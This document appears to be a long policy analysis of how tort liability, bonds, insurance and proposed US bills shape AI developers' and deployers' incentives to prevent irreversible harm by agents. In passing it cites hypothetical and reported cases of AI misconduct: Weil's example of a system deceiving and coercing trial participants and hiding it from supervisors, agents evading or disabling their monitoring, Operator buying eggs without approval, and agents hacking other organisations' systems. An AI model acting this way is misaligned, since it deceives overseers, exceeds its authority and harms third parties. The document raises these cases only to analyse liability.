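Suppose the storage deployer owns 200,000, it alone is strictly liable, and the developer has not trained its model to be careful with deletions. Without a recovery period, the deployer has a 2% chance each year of losing its 200,000, so it expects to pay 4,000. Delaying deletion would halve that expected payment, saving the deployer 2,000, but would cost it 3,000, so it does nothing. The customers' expected loss stays at 20,000 a year, and they recover only a fifth of it.

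The deployer's incentive is as weak as that of one firm in a chain of five that split the damages equally. In that chain the other four firms pay the rest, but here the customers are not compensated for it.

In Shavell's model, the size of the loss is fixed and the injurer can change only its probability. The problem is worse for precautions that limit the damage. Suppose the deployer could narrow the agent's credentials so that one mistake destroys records worth at most 250,000 instead of 1,000,000. The customers' expected harm would fall by 15,000 a year, but the deployer would save nothing, because it would still lose the 200,000 it owns after every accident. Limiting the damage benefits the deployer only if the loss falls below what it owns, as it would with a backup that lets an engineer restore the files for 500.

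Shavell shows that negligence suffers less from this problem than strict liability, because a firm that takes reasonable care escapes liability. If a careless deployer has to pay for every deletion, it can avoid an expected bill of 4,000 by spending 3,000 to delay deletion, so it does. Any deployer with assets above 150,000 would do the same, compared with 300,000 under strict liability. The advantage disappears if customers must prove that a recovery period would have saved their files, because the careless deployer then pays for only half of the deletions and the threshold returns to 300,000.

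Limited assets also encourage firms to start activities they should avoid. Shavell describes an electricity company that builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of harm, because the company has only $100 million to lose. If the clean-up service creates 10,000 a year in value, the strictly liable deployer expects to keep 6,000 of it, even though the service causes 20,000 of expected harm.

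### Making the developer pay the rest

If the deployer cannot pay the full damages, the law could make its supplier pay the rest. Hay and Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, study this rule for dangerous products such as guns. The user pays first, up to the value of their assets, and the manufacturer pays the shortfall. In the storage case, the deployer is the user and the developer is the manufacturer, so after a deletion the deployer pays 200,000 and the developer pays 800,000.

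| Precautions taken | Developer's cost | Deployer's cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16,000 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| Developer's only | 12,000 | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| Deployer's only | 8,000 | 5,000 | 13,000 |
| Both | 8,000 | 4,000 | 12,000 |

The developer now trains its model, because spending 4,000 saves it 8,000. The deployer still does not delay deletion, because delaying would save it only 1,000 once the developer has trained the model. The total cost falls from 20,000 to 14,000, and the customers receive full compensation.

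Hay and Spier find that the same pattern holds generally. Under this rule, manufacturers choose the right amount of safety given how users behave, and people buy the right quantity because prices rise to reflect the harm. Users are still too careless because they have too little to lose. Where users can pay in full, Hay and Spier prefer to hold only the users liable.

A fee discount for deployers that delay deletion could again improve on this result. Once the developer has trained its model, a recovery period would save the developer another 4,000 in expected damages and leave the deployer 2,000 worse off. A discount of 3,000 would therefore leave each firm 1,000 better off and reduce the total to 12,000. Hay and Spier's manufacturers cannot offer such a discount, because they typically cannot control how people use a product after the sale.

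An indemnity from a poor deployer has much the same effect as this rule. If both firms are strictly liable and the customers collect from the developer, the deployer's promise to repay everything is worth only 200,000, and the developer bears the other 800,000.

As De Chiara and colleagues point out, Hay and Spier assume that users can observe how much the manufacturer spent on safety. If they cannot, the manufacturer considers only the damages it expects to pay itself. A developer that expects to pay 800,000 would find the training worthwhile. If the deployer owned 700,000, the developer would owe only 300,000 and would skip the training, though the deployer would have enough at stake to delay deletion.

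The rule can also drive away harmless users. In one of Hay and Spier's examples, a product costs $10 to make. Of its buyers, 99% cause no harm and value it at $12.99, while the other 1% cause $300 of harm each and value it at $310.01. None of them could pay damages. A manufacturer that had to cover the harm but could not tell the buyers apart would need to charge everyone $13. The harmless buyers would leave, the price would rise to $310, and only the dangerous 1% would buy.

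Model developers are in a better position than this manufacturer. Anthropic's study of tool calls shows that a developer can partly see what its customers' agents do, so it could charge more for agents that delete files or send money without raising the price for those that draft letters. It would find it harder to tell which customers could pay for an accident. Hay and Spier show that when buyers' wealth is hidden, solvent buyers end up with products that are safer than is worthwhile, because they accept extra safety to avoid paying a price that includes other people's accidents. They conclude that the rule is worth having only when enough users are insolvent.

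### Harms that no developer could pay for

Hay and Spier assume that manufacturers can always pay. A developer has far more money than a storage start-up, but it can also cause far more harm, because one flaw in a model can appear in thousands of agents. If a faulty update made 20,000 deployers each lose records worth 1,000,000, the total loss would be 20 billion. If each deployer could restore its files for 500, the total would be 10 million. Making actions reversible therefore also helps keep damages within what a firm can pay.

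Suppose a developer has assets of 50 billion, and each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that its AI model causes irreversible harm of 500 billion. The expected harm is 50 million a year, but the developer expects to pay only 5 million. A safeguard that halves the risk is worth 25 million a year to society and 2.5 million to the developer. Chen and Hua's model includes an extreme risk of this kind.

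It is also unclear who should pay if the developer cannot. Hay and Spier illustrate this problem with the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, in which the bomber used fertiliser, diesel fuel and a rented truck from three different businesses. They ask whether all three should be liable for the 168 deaths, and leave the question open. With an AI agent, the candidates might include the cloud provider and the developer's main investors, who have less control over the agent's behaviour than the developer does.

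### Evidence from Texas oil wells

Small oil and gas producers have long been able to leave behind harm they cannot pay for. A producer is supposed to plug a well it no longer uses, which typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. But the smallest fifth of Texas producers had revenues of less than about $27,000 a year. A producer that went out of business could leave its wells "orphaned", meaning unplugged and without an owner able to pay.

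In June 2001, Texas passed a law requiring every producer to post a bond or similar security, which the state could draw on if the producer failed to meet its obligations. From March 2002, each producer had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, in a month that the state had assigned and the producer could not change. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) uses this staggered timing to compare the output of producers that already had bonds with that of similar producers that did not yet need them. For environmental harm, it mostly compares outcomes before and after the law.

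Boomhower's *Online Appendix* gives these estimates:

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Producers leaving the industry in the year the rule took effect | Up by 5 to 7 percentage points |
| Oil and gas output of the smallest 80% of producers | Down about 5% |
| Orphaned wells per lease, among departing producers | Down 65% |
| Violations of water protection rules, per lease | Down 25% |
| Well blowouts, per active drilling rig | Down 69% |

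The firms that left were mostly small. About 28% of the smallest fifth left that year, up from 17% the year before, while the rate among the largest fifth stayed at 7%. The number of wells orphaned by departing firms fell from about 16 a month to about three.

The results for exit and output are the most reliable, because small producers' output did not fall at licence renewal in other years. The blowout figure is weaker, since it comes from statewide totals and other things could have changed in Texas at the same time. When Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison, he found that blowouts fell by 51%, with a wide margin of error. He also checked the other rules that Texas changed in those two years and found them mainly procedural.

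Producers improved partly because a bond costs more for a risky firm. *Risky business* (American Economic Association, 2019) reports that insurers set premiums based on a driller's finances and safety record. Many small drillers cut production, those with the worst records left, and output moved to larger firms that followed the rules, so some of the gain came from changing which firms did the work. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) warns that such requirements can also exclude firms that have few assets but whose work is worth more than the harm it risks. Boomhower found that the drillers' lost production was mostly expensive to extract and may not have been worth its social cost.

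The bonds were small compared with the possible harm. The current Texas Natural Resources Code's *Blanket Bond* (2026) lets a producer with up to ten wells cover all of them with a $25,000 bond, which might pay to plug one. But even a small bond can matter. In the storage example, suppose the deployer with 200,000 must buy a bond that pays customers up to 150,000 more, at a price that reflects its risk. Delaying deletion would then save it 2,000 of its own money and 1,500 on the bond, which together exceed the 3,000 cost of the delay. The bond therefore changes the deployer's decision even though it covers only 15% of the harm.

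A small bond is much less useful for paying victims. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* puts the cost of cleaning up Texas wells at $37.9 billion, compared with $565 million in bonds. Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026) describes companies that put off this cost by keeping a well producing a minimal amount instead of plugging it. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, finds that owners often sell low-revenue wells to firms with lower revenues, and that the wells they sell are less likely to be plugged.

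A large company could do something similar by having a thinly funded subsidiary or contractor run a risky agent. Enforcement may not solve this. Macey, Baer and Drall, in *Too Liable To Regulate*, argue that regulators avoid acting against firms with very large clean-up obligations, apparently because a firm that collapses leaves the public with the bill.

Bonds would probably reflect risk less accurately for agents than they do for wells. An inspector can see an unplugged well and knows roughly what plugging it will cost. Someone who issues a bond for an agent has to estimate the chance of an unusual mistake and the value of data belonging to strangers, some of whom will never find out about the mistake.

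### How insurance changes care

Liability insurance provides money for victims, but it also makes the insurer pay for the firm's mistakes. According to Shavell, the effect of insurance on care depends on whether the insurer can see the firm's precautions. The table uses the earlier example of a deployer that has 200,000 and bears strict liability alone, with premiums equal to the claims the insurer expects to pay.

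| Insurance | Yearly cost without a recovery period | Yearly cost with one | Deployer delays deletion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,000 | 5,000 | No |
| Full cover, cheaper with a recovery period | 20,000 | 13,000 | Yes |
| Full cover at one price for everyone | 20,000 | 23,000 | No |
| The same, but the deployer pays the first 200,000 | 20,000 | 21,000 | No |
| Full cover, void without a recovery period | 14,000 | 13,000 | Yes |

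When the premium depends on the recovery period, the deployer can save 10,000 in premiums by spending 3,000 on that period. Insurance then gives the deployer a reason to spend the money that liability alone could not, because the insurer has to take the whole 1,000,000 into account. If everyone pays the same premium, the deployer has no reason to spend anything.

Insurers that cannot observe how much care a firm takes usually require a deductible, the part of each loss that the insured firm pays itself. The deductible would have to be at least 300,000 to make the recovery period worthwhile, and the deployer does not have that much. Deductibles therefore work better for a large developer than for the small firms whose incentives need the most correction.

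Raising premiums after a claim would not help much either, because serious accidents are too rare. A deployer without a recovery period would have an 82% chance of making no claims over ten years, compared with 90% for a deployer that has a recovery period.

In the last row, the deployer has a strong reason to take care, but the customers are at risk. If the deployer lets its recovery period lapse, the insurer can refuse the claim, and the customers are back to sharing 200,000. They would be better off if the insurer checked the setting during the year and charged the deployer more when it changed.

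Insurers can easily verify some precautions against irreversible actions. Software can confirm that deleted files are recoverable for 30 days, that backups sit in a separate account and that the agent's credentials do not allow deletion. It can also confirm that an approval gate exists, but not that the operator reads the requests. Shavell similarly distinguishes safety equipment, which insurers can inspect, from behaviour, which they often cannot. Insurance should therefore encourage recovery periods more than careful review by operators.

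The deployer would not buy any of these policies voluntarily, because having no insurance costs it only 4,000. Most of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on its customers. In Shavell's $30,000 example, 70% of the premium for full cover would go towards damages the buyer could not have paid. A firm that dislikes risk may still buy cover if it has enough assets to protect. Otherwise, a client or the law has to require it.

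### What insurers offered in 2026

Until recently, many businesses had "silent" cover for AI, meaning that their policies did not mention AI and so might cover losses it caused. Fenwick, a law firm, notes that cyber policies could cover data breaches involving AI, and that technology errors and omissions policies could cover harm from software failures. Insurers are now stating explicitly whether they cover AI, and they exclude it more often than they include it.

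In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. The third, ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), applies to policies that cover a firm's products and completed work.

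This third form defines generative AI as a trained system "with the ability to create content or responses", including text and code. An agent built on a language model meets this definition even if the harm came from a delete command, because the definition depends on what the system can do. A deployer could still argue that a particular loss arose from something else, such as a badly labelled folder. The form makes no exception for firms with approval gates or backups, so careful firms lose their cover too.

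Nobody yet knows how many insurers use these forms. In Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (July 2026), the insurance lawyer Alana McMullin reported that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use them. She expected rapid adoption, but thought some insurers might charge extra for AI risks instead, because businesses now use AI everywhere and may reject policies that exclude it. Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at ISO's parent company, Verisk, did not know how many insurers had adopted them.

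For deleted records, the ISO forms may matter less than they seem to, because a general liability policy may not treat lost data as property damage. The storage deployer would more naturally rely on its errors and omissions policy. The insurer Berkley introduced an AI exclusion for errors and omissions, directors' and fiduciary policies in 2025, which Insurance Journal describes as "absolute". It removes cover for any use or development of AI and for claims about the policyholder's AI policies and procedures, which would probably include a claim that staff supervised an agent badly.

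An exclusion can make a firm more careful by putting its own money back at risk. A deployer with 500,000 in assets and full cover at a flat premium has no reason to delay deletion. Once its insurer excludes AI, adding a recovery period saves the deployer 5,000 a year, so it adds one. Deletions then happen half as often, but the customers bear 5,000 a year of expected loss that the insurer used to pay. If the deployer has only 200,000, it remains careless after the exclusion, and the customers bear 16,000 a year.

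Some insurers are selling the cover that others exclude. Independent Insurance Agents & Brokers of America's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* names Munich Re and Armilla. It also describes Testudo, a start-up that planned to sell policies through the Lloyd's market from late 2025. Testudo's policy was to cover injury, property damage, unauthorised disclosure of data, and financial loss that AI errors cause to third parties. These financial losses include many that tort law does not compensate. But insurance pays only what the insured firm legally owes, so it would not help a stranger who has no legal claim against the firm.

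Testudo planned to insure companies that use other firms' AI systems. It would not yet accept developers, or vendors that adapt a foundation model into a specific application. A dental practice that buys a filing agent could therefore get cover, but the storage deployer that built its own agent probably could not. The policy would also be "claims-made", which generally means it pays only for claims made while it is in force. Victims who discover a leak two years after the deployer has closed would be unlikely to benefit.

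The brokers' association also reports that Testudo would not require invasive, time-consuming audits. That makes the policy easier to buy, but an insurer that inspects less has less basis for offering careful firms a lower price. Neither the ISO form nor the association's description of Testudo's policy mentions a requirement or discount for approval gates, backups or limits on destructive actions. A business that wants a lower premium for its precautions would have to raise them with its insurer.

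Certification could give insurers some of the missing information without a separate audit for each policy. One example is AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from a company that also works on insuring them. Such a certificate would help insurers most if it covered the deployer's actual settings and stayed current as the deployer changed its tools and the developer updated the model.

Insurers could eventually detect differences between developers' models that no single deployer can. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 storage services that all delay deletion, and half of them use a model whose developer trained it to be careful. The insurer would expect about 25 permanent deletions a year among the 5,000 services using the careful model, and about 50 among the others. That difference is large enough to justify charging services more for using the riskier model, which would give its developer a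 commercial reason to improve it. Detecting the difference would take longer in practice, because developers replace their models every few months and claims can take years to arrive. McMullin also says that most AI lawsuits so far concern matters such as intellectual property, privacy and discrimination, so insurers have few past claims about destructive agents.

Covering many users of the same model is also dangerous for the insurer. Expected claims from the 10,000 services would be about 75 million a year, and the insurer would charge roughly that in premiums. If one faulty update led to permanent deletions at 10% of the services in the same week, claims would total 1 billion, or more than 13 years of premiums. An insurer can cap what it pays for any one event, but the services' customers would then again depend on what the deployers and the developer could afford.

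## Proposed liability rules and the caution each would reward

Reformers have proposed making firms pay for more kinds of accident, making them pay for disasters that have not happened yet, or excusing them if they accept outside checks. Only some of these proposals would reward a firm for making its agent's actions reversible.

| Proposal | Who pays, and when | What someone must show | Does avoiding irreversible harm lower the bill? |
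|---|---|---|---|
| Extra damages for near misses | Developer or deployer, after a small harm that could have been a disaster | The victim proves the harm, and the court estimates the larger risk | Ordinary damages fall, but the extra damages may not |
| No-fault enterprise liability | Manufacturer and deployer, after any physical injury | The injury arose from use of the system | Yes for injuries, no for lost data or money |
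| Compulsory insurance or bonds | The firm pays in advance, and the insurer pays victims | The victim still has to prove a legal claim | Only if the price depends on precautions |
| Safe harbour | The victim or a professional user, instead of the developer | The developer passed an audit or disclosed enough | Only if the audit tests for it |
| Liability of the agent itself | A company that owns the agent's assets, after a harm | The action came from that company's agent | Only if the company has enough to lose |

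### Extra damages for near misses

Strict liability, which Gabriel Weil supports, does not by itself solve the problem of harms too large for any developer to pay for. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) therefore proposes charging firms for the risk of such harms when a smaller accident reveals it. In Weil's example, an AI system running a trial of a risky drug cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. The drug then causes $100,000 of harm to each of the 100 participants. If releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm was $2 billion, and Weil would award each participant another $20 million.

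The same method works with smaller figures. Suppose a developer's agents cause 100 small harms in a year by getting around their controls, and each victim can claim 100,000. Suppose each incident also carried a 0.1% chance of causing a harm of 1 billion, which the developer could not pay. To restore the incentive for caution, the court must add 0.1% of 1 billion, or 1 million, to each award. The developer's yearly liability rises from 10 million to 110 million.

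This assumes that every near miss carried a separate risk and led to an award. If all 100 came from one release with a single 0.1% chance of disaster, the court should add only 10,000 to each award. If the risks were separate but another 100 near misses went undetected, it should add 2,000,000. A disaster would bankrupt a developer with assets of 200 million, so that developer already expects to lose 200,000 per near miss, and the court should add only 800,000.

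Weil gives a general formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. A plaintiff's extra damages are

N × (Cₚ / Cₜ) × (Eₚ / Eₐ)

N is the expected harm that nobody could compensate, here 100 million. Cₚ/Cₜ is the plaintiff's share of the harm that the firm can compensate, here one hundredth. Eₚ measures how far precautions against this plaintiff's injury also reduce the larger risk, and Eₐ is the average for all such injuries. Eₚ is 1 if halving the plaintiff's expected harm also halves the larger risk, and 0.2 if it reduces the larger risk by only 10%. A customer would therefore receive little extra if an agent deleted their files after misreading a folder name, but much more if it deleted them after disabling its monitoring.

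The formula gives different incentives from a flat addition to every award:

| Developer's choice | Chance of disaster | Small harms | Bill with a flat 1,000,000 added | Bill under Weil's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new precaution | Unchanged | 100 | 110 million | 110 million |
| Training the model to respect its controls | Halved | 50 | 55 million | 55 million |
| A recovery period that works half of the time | Unchanged | 50 | 55 million | 105 million |

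With a flat addition, the recovery period saves as much as the training, even though it does nothing about the possible disaster. Under Weil's formula, the recovery period saves only the 5 million in ordinary damages, because the remaining victims share the same 100 million.

But if the recovery period worked every time, no customer would lose anything and nobody could sue, so damages would fall to zero even though the model could still get around its controls. In comments on *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil accepts that firms might eliminate the small incidents without doing much about the catastrophic risk, so he wants courts to give heavy weight to the link between the two. This helps only if some victims remain to sue.

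Existing law is also far from this proposal. American courts can impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, but that doctrine covers uncommon activities with a high risk of physical harm, so most lost files and misdirected payments would fall outside it. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. In his drug example, the punitive damages are 200 times the compensation, whereas the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards above a single-digit multiple would be constitutional. Weil thinks the change is more likely to come from legislation than from the courts. According to the abstract of *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he also wants legislation to send part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund. The firm would still pay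 the full amount, but victims would receive less of a windfall.

### Estimating the risk, and hiding the evidence

The most serious objection to Weil's plan is that nobody can reliably estimate a 0.1% chance of something that has never happened. He suggests testing a model for specific routes to disaster. Some tests would estimate how likely the model is to be capable of taking a route, and others how likely it would be to take it if it could. If those chances are 2% and 5%, the combined chance is 0.1%. The total for all the tested routes is a minimum estimate of the overall risk, because the testers will have missed some routes.

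Small errors in these estimates greatly change the award. The right addition is 100,000 if the true chance is 0.01%, and 10 million if it is 1%. Two juries that hear different experts on the same model could reach figures a hundred times apart.

Weil replies that regulators need the same estimate to decide which safety rules are worth their cost, and must make it before any system has failed. That is fair, but he also says that N should reflect what the developer knew or should have known when it released the model. The failure can show experts which routes to investigate, but it should not raise their estimate of the original risk. A jury that has just heard how an agent deceived people will struggle to keep that distinction. Agreed tests published before the accident would reduce the disagreement more than hindsight does.

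Firms would also have a stronger reason to hide near misses. In the example, hiding one saves the developer 1.1 million instead of 100,000. If a quarter of hidden incidents are eventually discovered, the penalty would have to be at least 4.4 million to make hiding them unprofitable. Victims can rarely expose a hidden incident, so a duty to report near misses would be an important part of the scheme. It would include those in which an approval gate stopped the agent and nobody was hurt.

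Weil concedes that the plan works badly if near misses are rare. A firm that expects its first serious failure to be the catastrophe does not expect to pay anything beforehand. Chen and Hua's proposal to make firms pay more than the harm they cause in ordinary accidents has the same limitation.

### No-fault payment for physical injuries

*Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* (Logue, 2026) proposes that manufacturers and deployers pay for all physical injuries arising from the use of AI systems, whether or not anyone was careless. Victims would claim from an administrative scheme modelled on workers' compensation, which pays fixed benefits, and would lose the right to sue for the same injuries.

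Logue gives three conditions for such a rule. The firm must be able to prevent the harm more cheaply than anyone else whom liability would influence. Consumers must have little financial reason to avoid risky products. He thinks this is true because health insurers do not charge consumers more for using such products. The accidents that remain must be independent enough of one another for firms to insure against them.

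Under this scheme, a hospital agent that asks a doctor before erasing an allergy would lower its owner's bill whenever the question prevented an injury. Nobody would have to decide whether a careful firm would have included the question. Fixed benefits can encourage more care than negligence law even if each victim receives much less than their loss, provided that enough victims are paid and the benefits are not too low. Suppose an injury costs the patient 1,000,000 and patients can now prove negligence 30% of the time, so a careless firm expects to pay 300,000. A scheme that paid 400,000 in 90% of cases would raise this to 360,000, but one that paid 300,000 would lower it to 270,000. The scheme would also have to divide each payment between the manufacturer and the deployer, and a fixed split could leave both with too little reason to take precautions.

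Logue would not extend the scheme to financial advice, because a market crash hurts everyone at once and no adviser can control it. He would instead hold advisers to a stricter duty of care, with strict liability for failures of execution. Sending money to the wrong account seems to be such a failure, but an adviser normally owes duties to its own clients, so a stranger might still have no claim.

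He does not place lost data in either group. It meets his conditions fairly well, since strangers can do almost nothing to protect their records and most wrongful deletions are unrelated to each other. The exception is again a faulty update shared by many agents, which would be as hard to insure as a market crash.

### Compulsory insurance, bonds and shared funds

Weil would also require developers and deployers to carry liability insurance, with the required amount rising with a system's dangerous capabilities. A company that could neither get coverage nor raise enough capital to insure itself could not release the system. The company would bear the cost of coverage as soon as the system was in use, which matters when managers do not expect a lawsuit for years.

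The amount of cover required affects which precautions are worth taking. Boomhower's evidence from Texas suggests that even a small bond can make firms more careful about the chance of an accident. Much more cover is needed to reward precautions that limit the damage. If the storage deployer had to insure the first 1,000,000 of any loss, the narrower credentials described earlier, which limit the loss to 250,000, would cut its premium from 20,000 to 5,000. If the law required cover of only 200,000, the premium would be 4,000 with or without them.

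Insurers have little experience with destructive agents, so they may charge careful and careless firms alike, or refuse to cover useful products from small companies. Weil would accept some delay because he thinks firms should often proceed more slowly until they can show their systems are safe. This argument is more persuasive for a new frontier model than for a dental practice's filing agent. *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* (Weil and Arnold, 2025) adds that insurance complements clear liability rules but cannot replace them. An insurer has no reason to charge more for a careless agent if the people it harms have no legal claim.

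Some proposals would spread the largest losses across an industry. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required American nuclear operators to carry insurance up to a limit and capped their liability. Weil opposes copying this for AI because a cap removes a firm's reason to prevent losses above it. He also thinks regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe but do not yet know how to make the most capable AI systems safe.

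A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would instead make frontier AI firms jointly pay the damages that one of them could not. Each firm's share would depend on its riskiness, which a formula might estimate from its computing power and AI revenue. For the earlier developer with assets of 50 billion, a safeguard against a harm of 500 billion was worth only 2.5 million a year. If four similar firms had to contribute up to 50 billion each, the safeguard would save them a combined 10 million a year, so they would have good reason to press the developer to adopt it, or even to help pay for it. But a formula based on computing power and revenue would not reduce the developer's share when it added an approval gate.

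### Immunity in exchange for audits or disclosure

A safe harbour protects a firm from liability if it meets certain conditions. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes two such bills from 2025. California's SB 813 would let the state's attorney general license private organisations to certify AI developers. A developer that passed an audit would have a defence against lawsuits over personal injury or property damage. The federal RISE Act would protect developers from liability for errors when licensed professionals, such as doctors or lawyers, use their systems. The professional would be responsible for the harm instead. To qualify, the developer would have to publish detailed documentation, including known failures, and avoid reckless or fraudulent conduct.

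The audits under SB 813 would cover major risks such as cyberattacks and catastrophic threats, but the defence would extend to ordinary injuries and property damage. A developer could therefore pass an audit for one danger and gain protection from claims about another. The storage example shows why this matters. Suppose the deployer delays deletion, a certificate costs the developer 1,000 a year, and courts wrongly blame a careful developer for 30% of the remaining deletions:

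| Developer's choice | Its expected yearly cost | Yearly chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Trains its model, no certificate | 5,500 | 0.5% |
| Trains its model to earn a certificate | 5,000 | 0.5% |
| Gets a certificate that does not test deletions, no training | 1,000 | 1% |

If a certificate requires the training, it protects the developer from court errors, and customers are just as safe but lose their chance of compensation. The harm doubles if the certificate doesn't cover deletions.

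Developers would choose and pay their certifiers, so Haykel worries that certifiers would compete by being lenient. The attorney general could withdraw a lenient certifier's licence, but might lack the expertise to know when to do so. Haykel's example of a failed safeguard is the approval gate in OpenAI's agent Operator, which was designed to get permission before irreversible actions such as payments. In February 2025, Operator spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without asking him. An auditor who checked only that the gate existed would have approved the safeguard.

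Supporters of safe harbours think that unlimited liability could be worse. Dean Ball, in his newsletter Hyperdimensional (2025), fears that broad tort liability would halt the growth of American software, and suggests protecting developers that meet industry standards. Their strongest argument is that firms can meet a known standard but cannot predict what a jury will call reasonable. Weil and Arnold reply that limiting tort liability is risky under uncertainty. If the standard omits an important precaution, victims cannot use the courts to correct it.

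Ball's more original idea is to have AI systems negotiate a contract for each commercial use of an agent, with more generous cover for a florist than for a hospital. In return, developers would be immune from tort claims. A reader objected that bystanders have no contract with the developer. Ball had suggested that the contracts could provide for third parties, and that legislators could set minimum terms. Bystanders would have to rely mostly on those minimum terms, because neither party to the negotiation has much reason to pay for a stranger's loss.

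Neither SB 813 nor the RISE Act, as Haykel describes them, requires a developer to make actions reversible. The RISE Act places a professional between the system and the client, which is a loose form of human approval because the professional need not approve each action. The academic model in *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) comes closer. It would let the people an agent affects vote with contributions on whether the agent receives more computing power. The deployer would post a bond, and its liability would be capped while it stayed within the approved limits. The model is meant only for agents whose effects people can reverse, and it excludes irreversible harm.

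That exclusion is sensible, because the voting rule gives more weight to the number of people on each side than to the size of each person's stake. Each side's support is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. Five supporters who contribute 4 each therefore have 100 in support, while one objector who contributes 36 has only 36. An outvoted objector can recover from a temporary inconvenience, but not from the loss of irreplaceable files. A legislature could use a simpler version of the idea and cap a deployer's liability only for deletions that the deployer kept recoverable for 30 days.

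### Making the agent itself pay

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) start with how hard it can be to work out which agent caused a harm. They imagine an assistant that makes 17 copies of itself to improve a home's internet connection and consults several other companies' agents. Three months later, the FBI finds that the home has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the one that approved the connection.

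Their solution is an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a legal entity that people own and AI agents run. It could hold money, sign contracts and be sued. An agent would need the A-corp's digital certificate to act on its behalf, so each such action would be traceable to the A-corp and its owners. Anyone harmed by such an action would collect damages from the A-corp, and the owners might also be liable if they could reasonably have prevented the harm.

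Arbel and colleagues expect this to make the agents themselves more careful. An agent needs computing power and money to achieve almost any goal, and an A-corp that pays damages has less of both. Its managing agents would therefore avoid costly accidents and share control only with agents they trusted. A-corps that failed to do this would eventually run out of money. This incentive would work even if the agents were not conscious and did not care about the law.

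The agent's assets limit how well this works. An A-corp that ran the storage service could be as judgment-proof as a poor deployer, and would need assets of 300,000 before delaying deletion was worthwhile. Owners could also put their riskiest agents in the poorest A-corps, much as oil companies sell old wells to financially weaker firms. Compulsory insurance would reduce this problem, as would holding owners liable when they give an A-corp too little capital.

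The incentive also depends on agents planning ahead. An agent that exists only to finish today's clean-up loses nothing if its A-corp goes bankrupt next year. Arbel and colleagues are mainly concerned with future agents that run for long periods with little supervision, and the argument is stronger for those. Even then, careless A-corps would disappear only after causing accidents, so bankruptcy is a poor way to select for caution when victims cannot get back what they lost.

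The certificates would be useful sooner. A person who lost a place on a gym's waiting list could find out whose agent had removed them, and the owner would know they could no longer avoid liability by using an anonymous agent. Arbel and colleagues think voluntary adoption will not be enough, which seems right because the firms with the most to hide would be the last to register.

### Bills in Congress

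Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue developers in federal court over defective designs or inadequate warnings. A deployer would take on a developer's liability mainly by substantially modifying a system or deliberately misusing it. The storage developer would probably argue that connecting its model to a delete command was a substantial modification. If courts agreed, the bill would encourage deployers to delay deletion. Otherwise, it would put more pressure on developers to train their models to be cautious about deleting data.

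Later proposals responded to agents that break into other organisations' systems. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make developers and operators of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking. The bill's supporters argued that this would give firms more reason to prevent such attacks, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. The bill would reward firms for giving agents narrow credentials and monitoring them closely. It would probably do little for the storage customers, because the deployer's agent had permission to delete files.

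The draft CLAIM Act, from the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 7 October 2026). In the earlier example with incomplete damages, the developer would train its model if the Act raised average damages from 350,000 to more than 400,000. The effect on deployers depends on whether the developer's new liability adds to theirs or replaces part of it.

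Senate negotiators were working in September on a broader draft. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would give AI firms a duty of care, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. A federal duty could help people with purely financial losses, who often have no negligence claim today, but only if it covers such losses and lets victims sue. Otherwise, overriding state law could leave them worse off.

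The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026 is mainly about stopping dangerous models. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a risk to the Commerce Department.

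Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, criticises the draft because evaluators could certify themselves and the department would have to persuade a federal court before blocking a model. The draft requires the court to consider the harm a block would do to the model's developer, its users and the public, but not the harm from leaving the model in use. Hashim also finds the draft's provisions on company security better than those in the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July.

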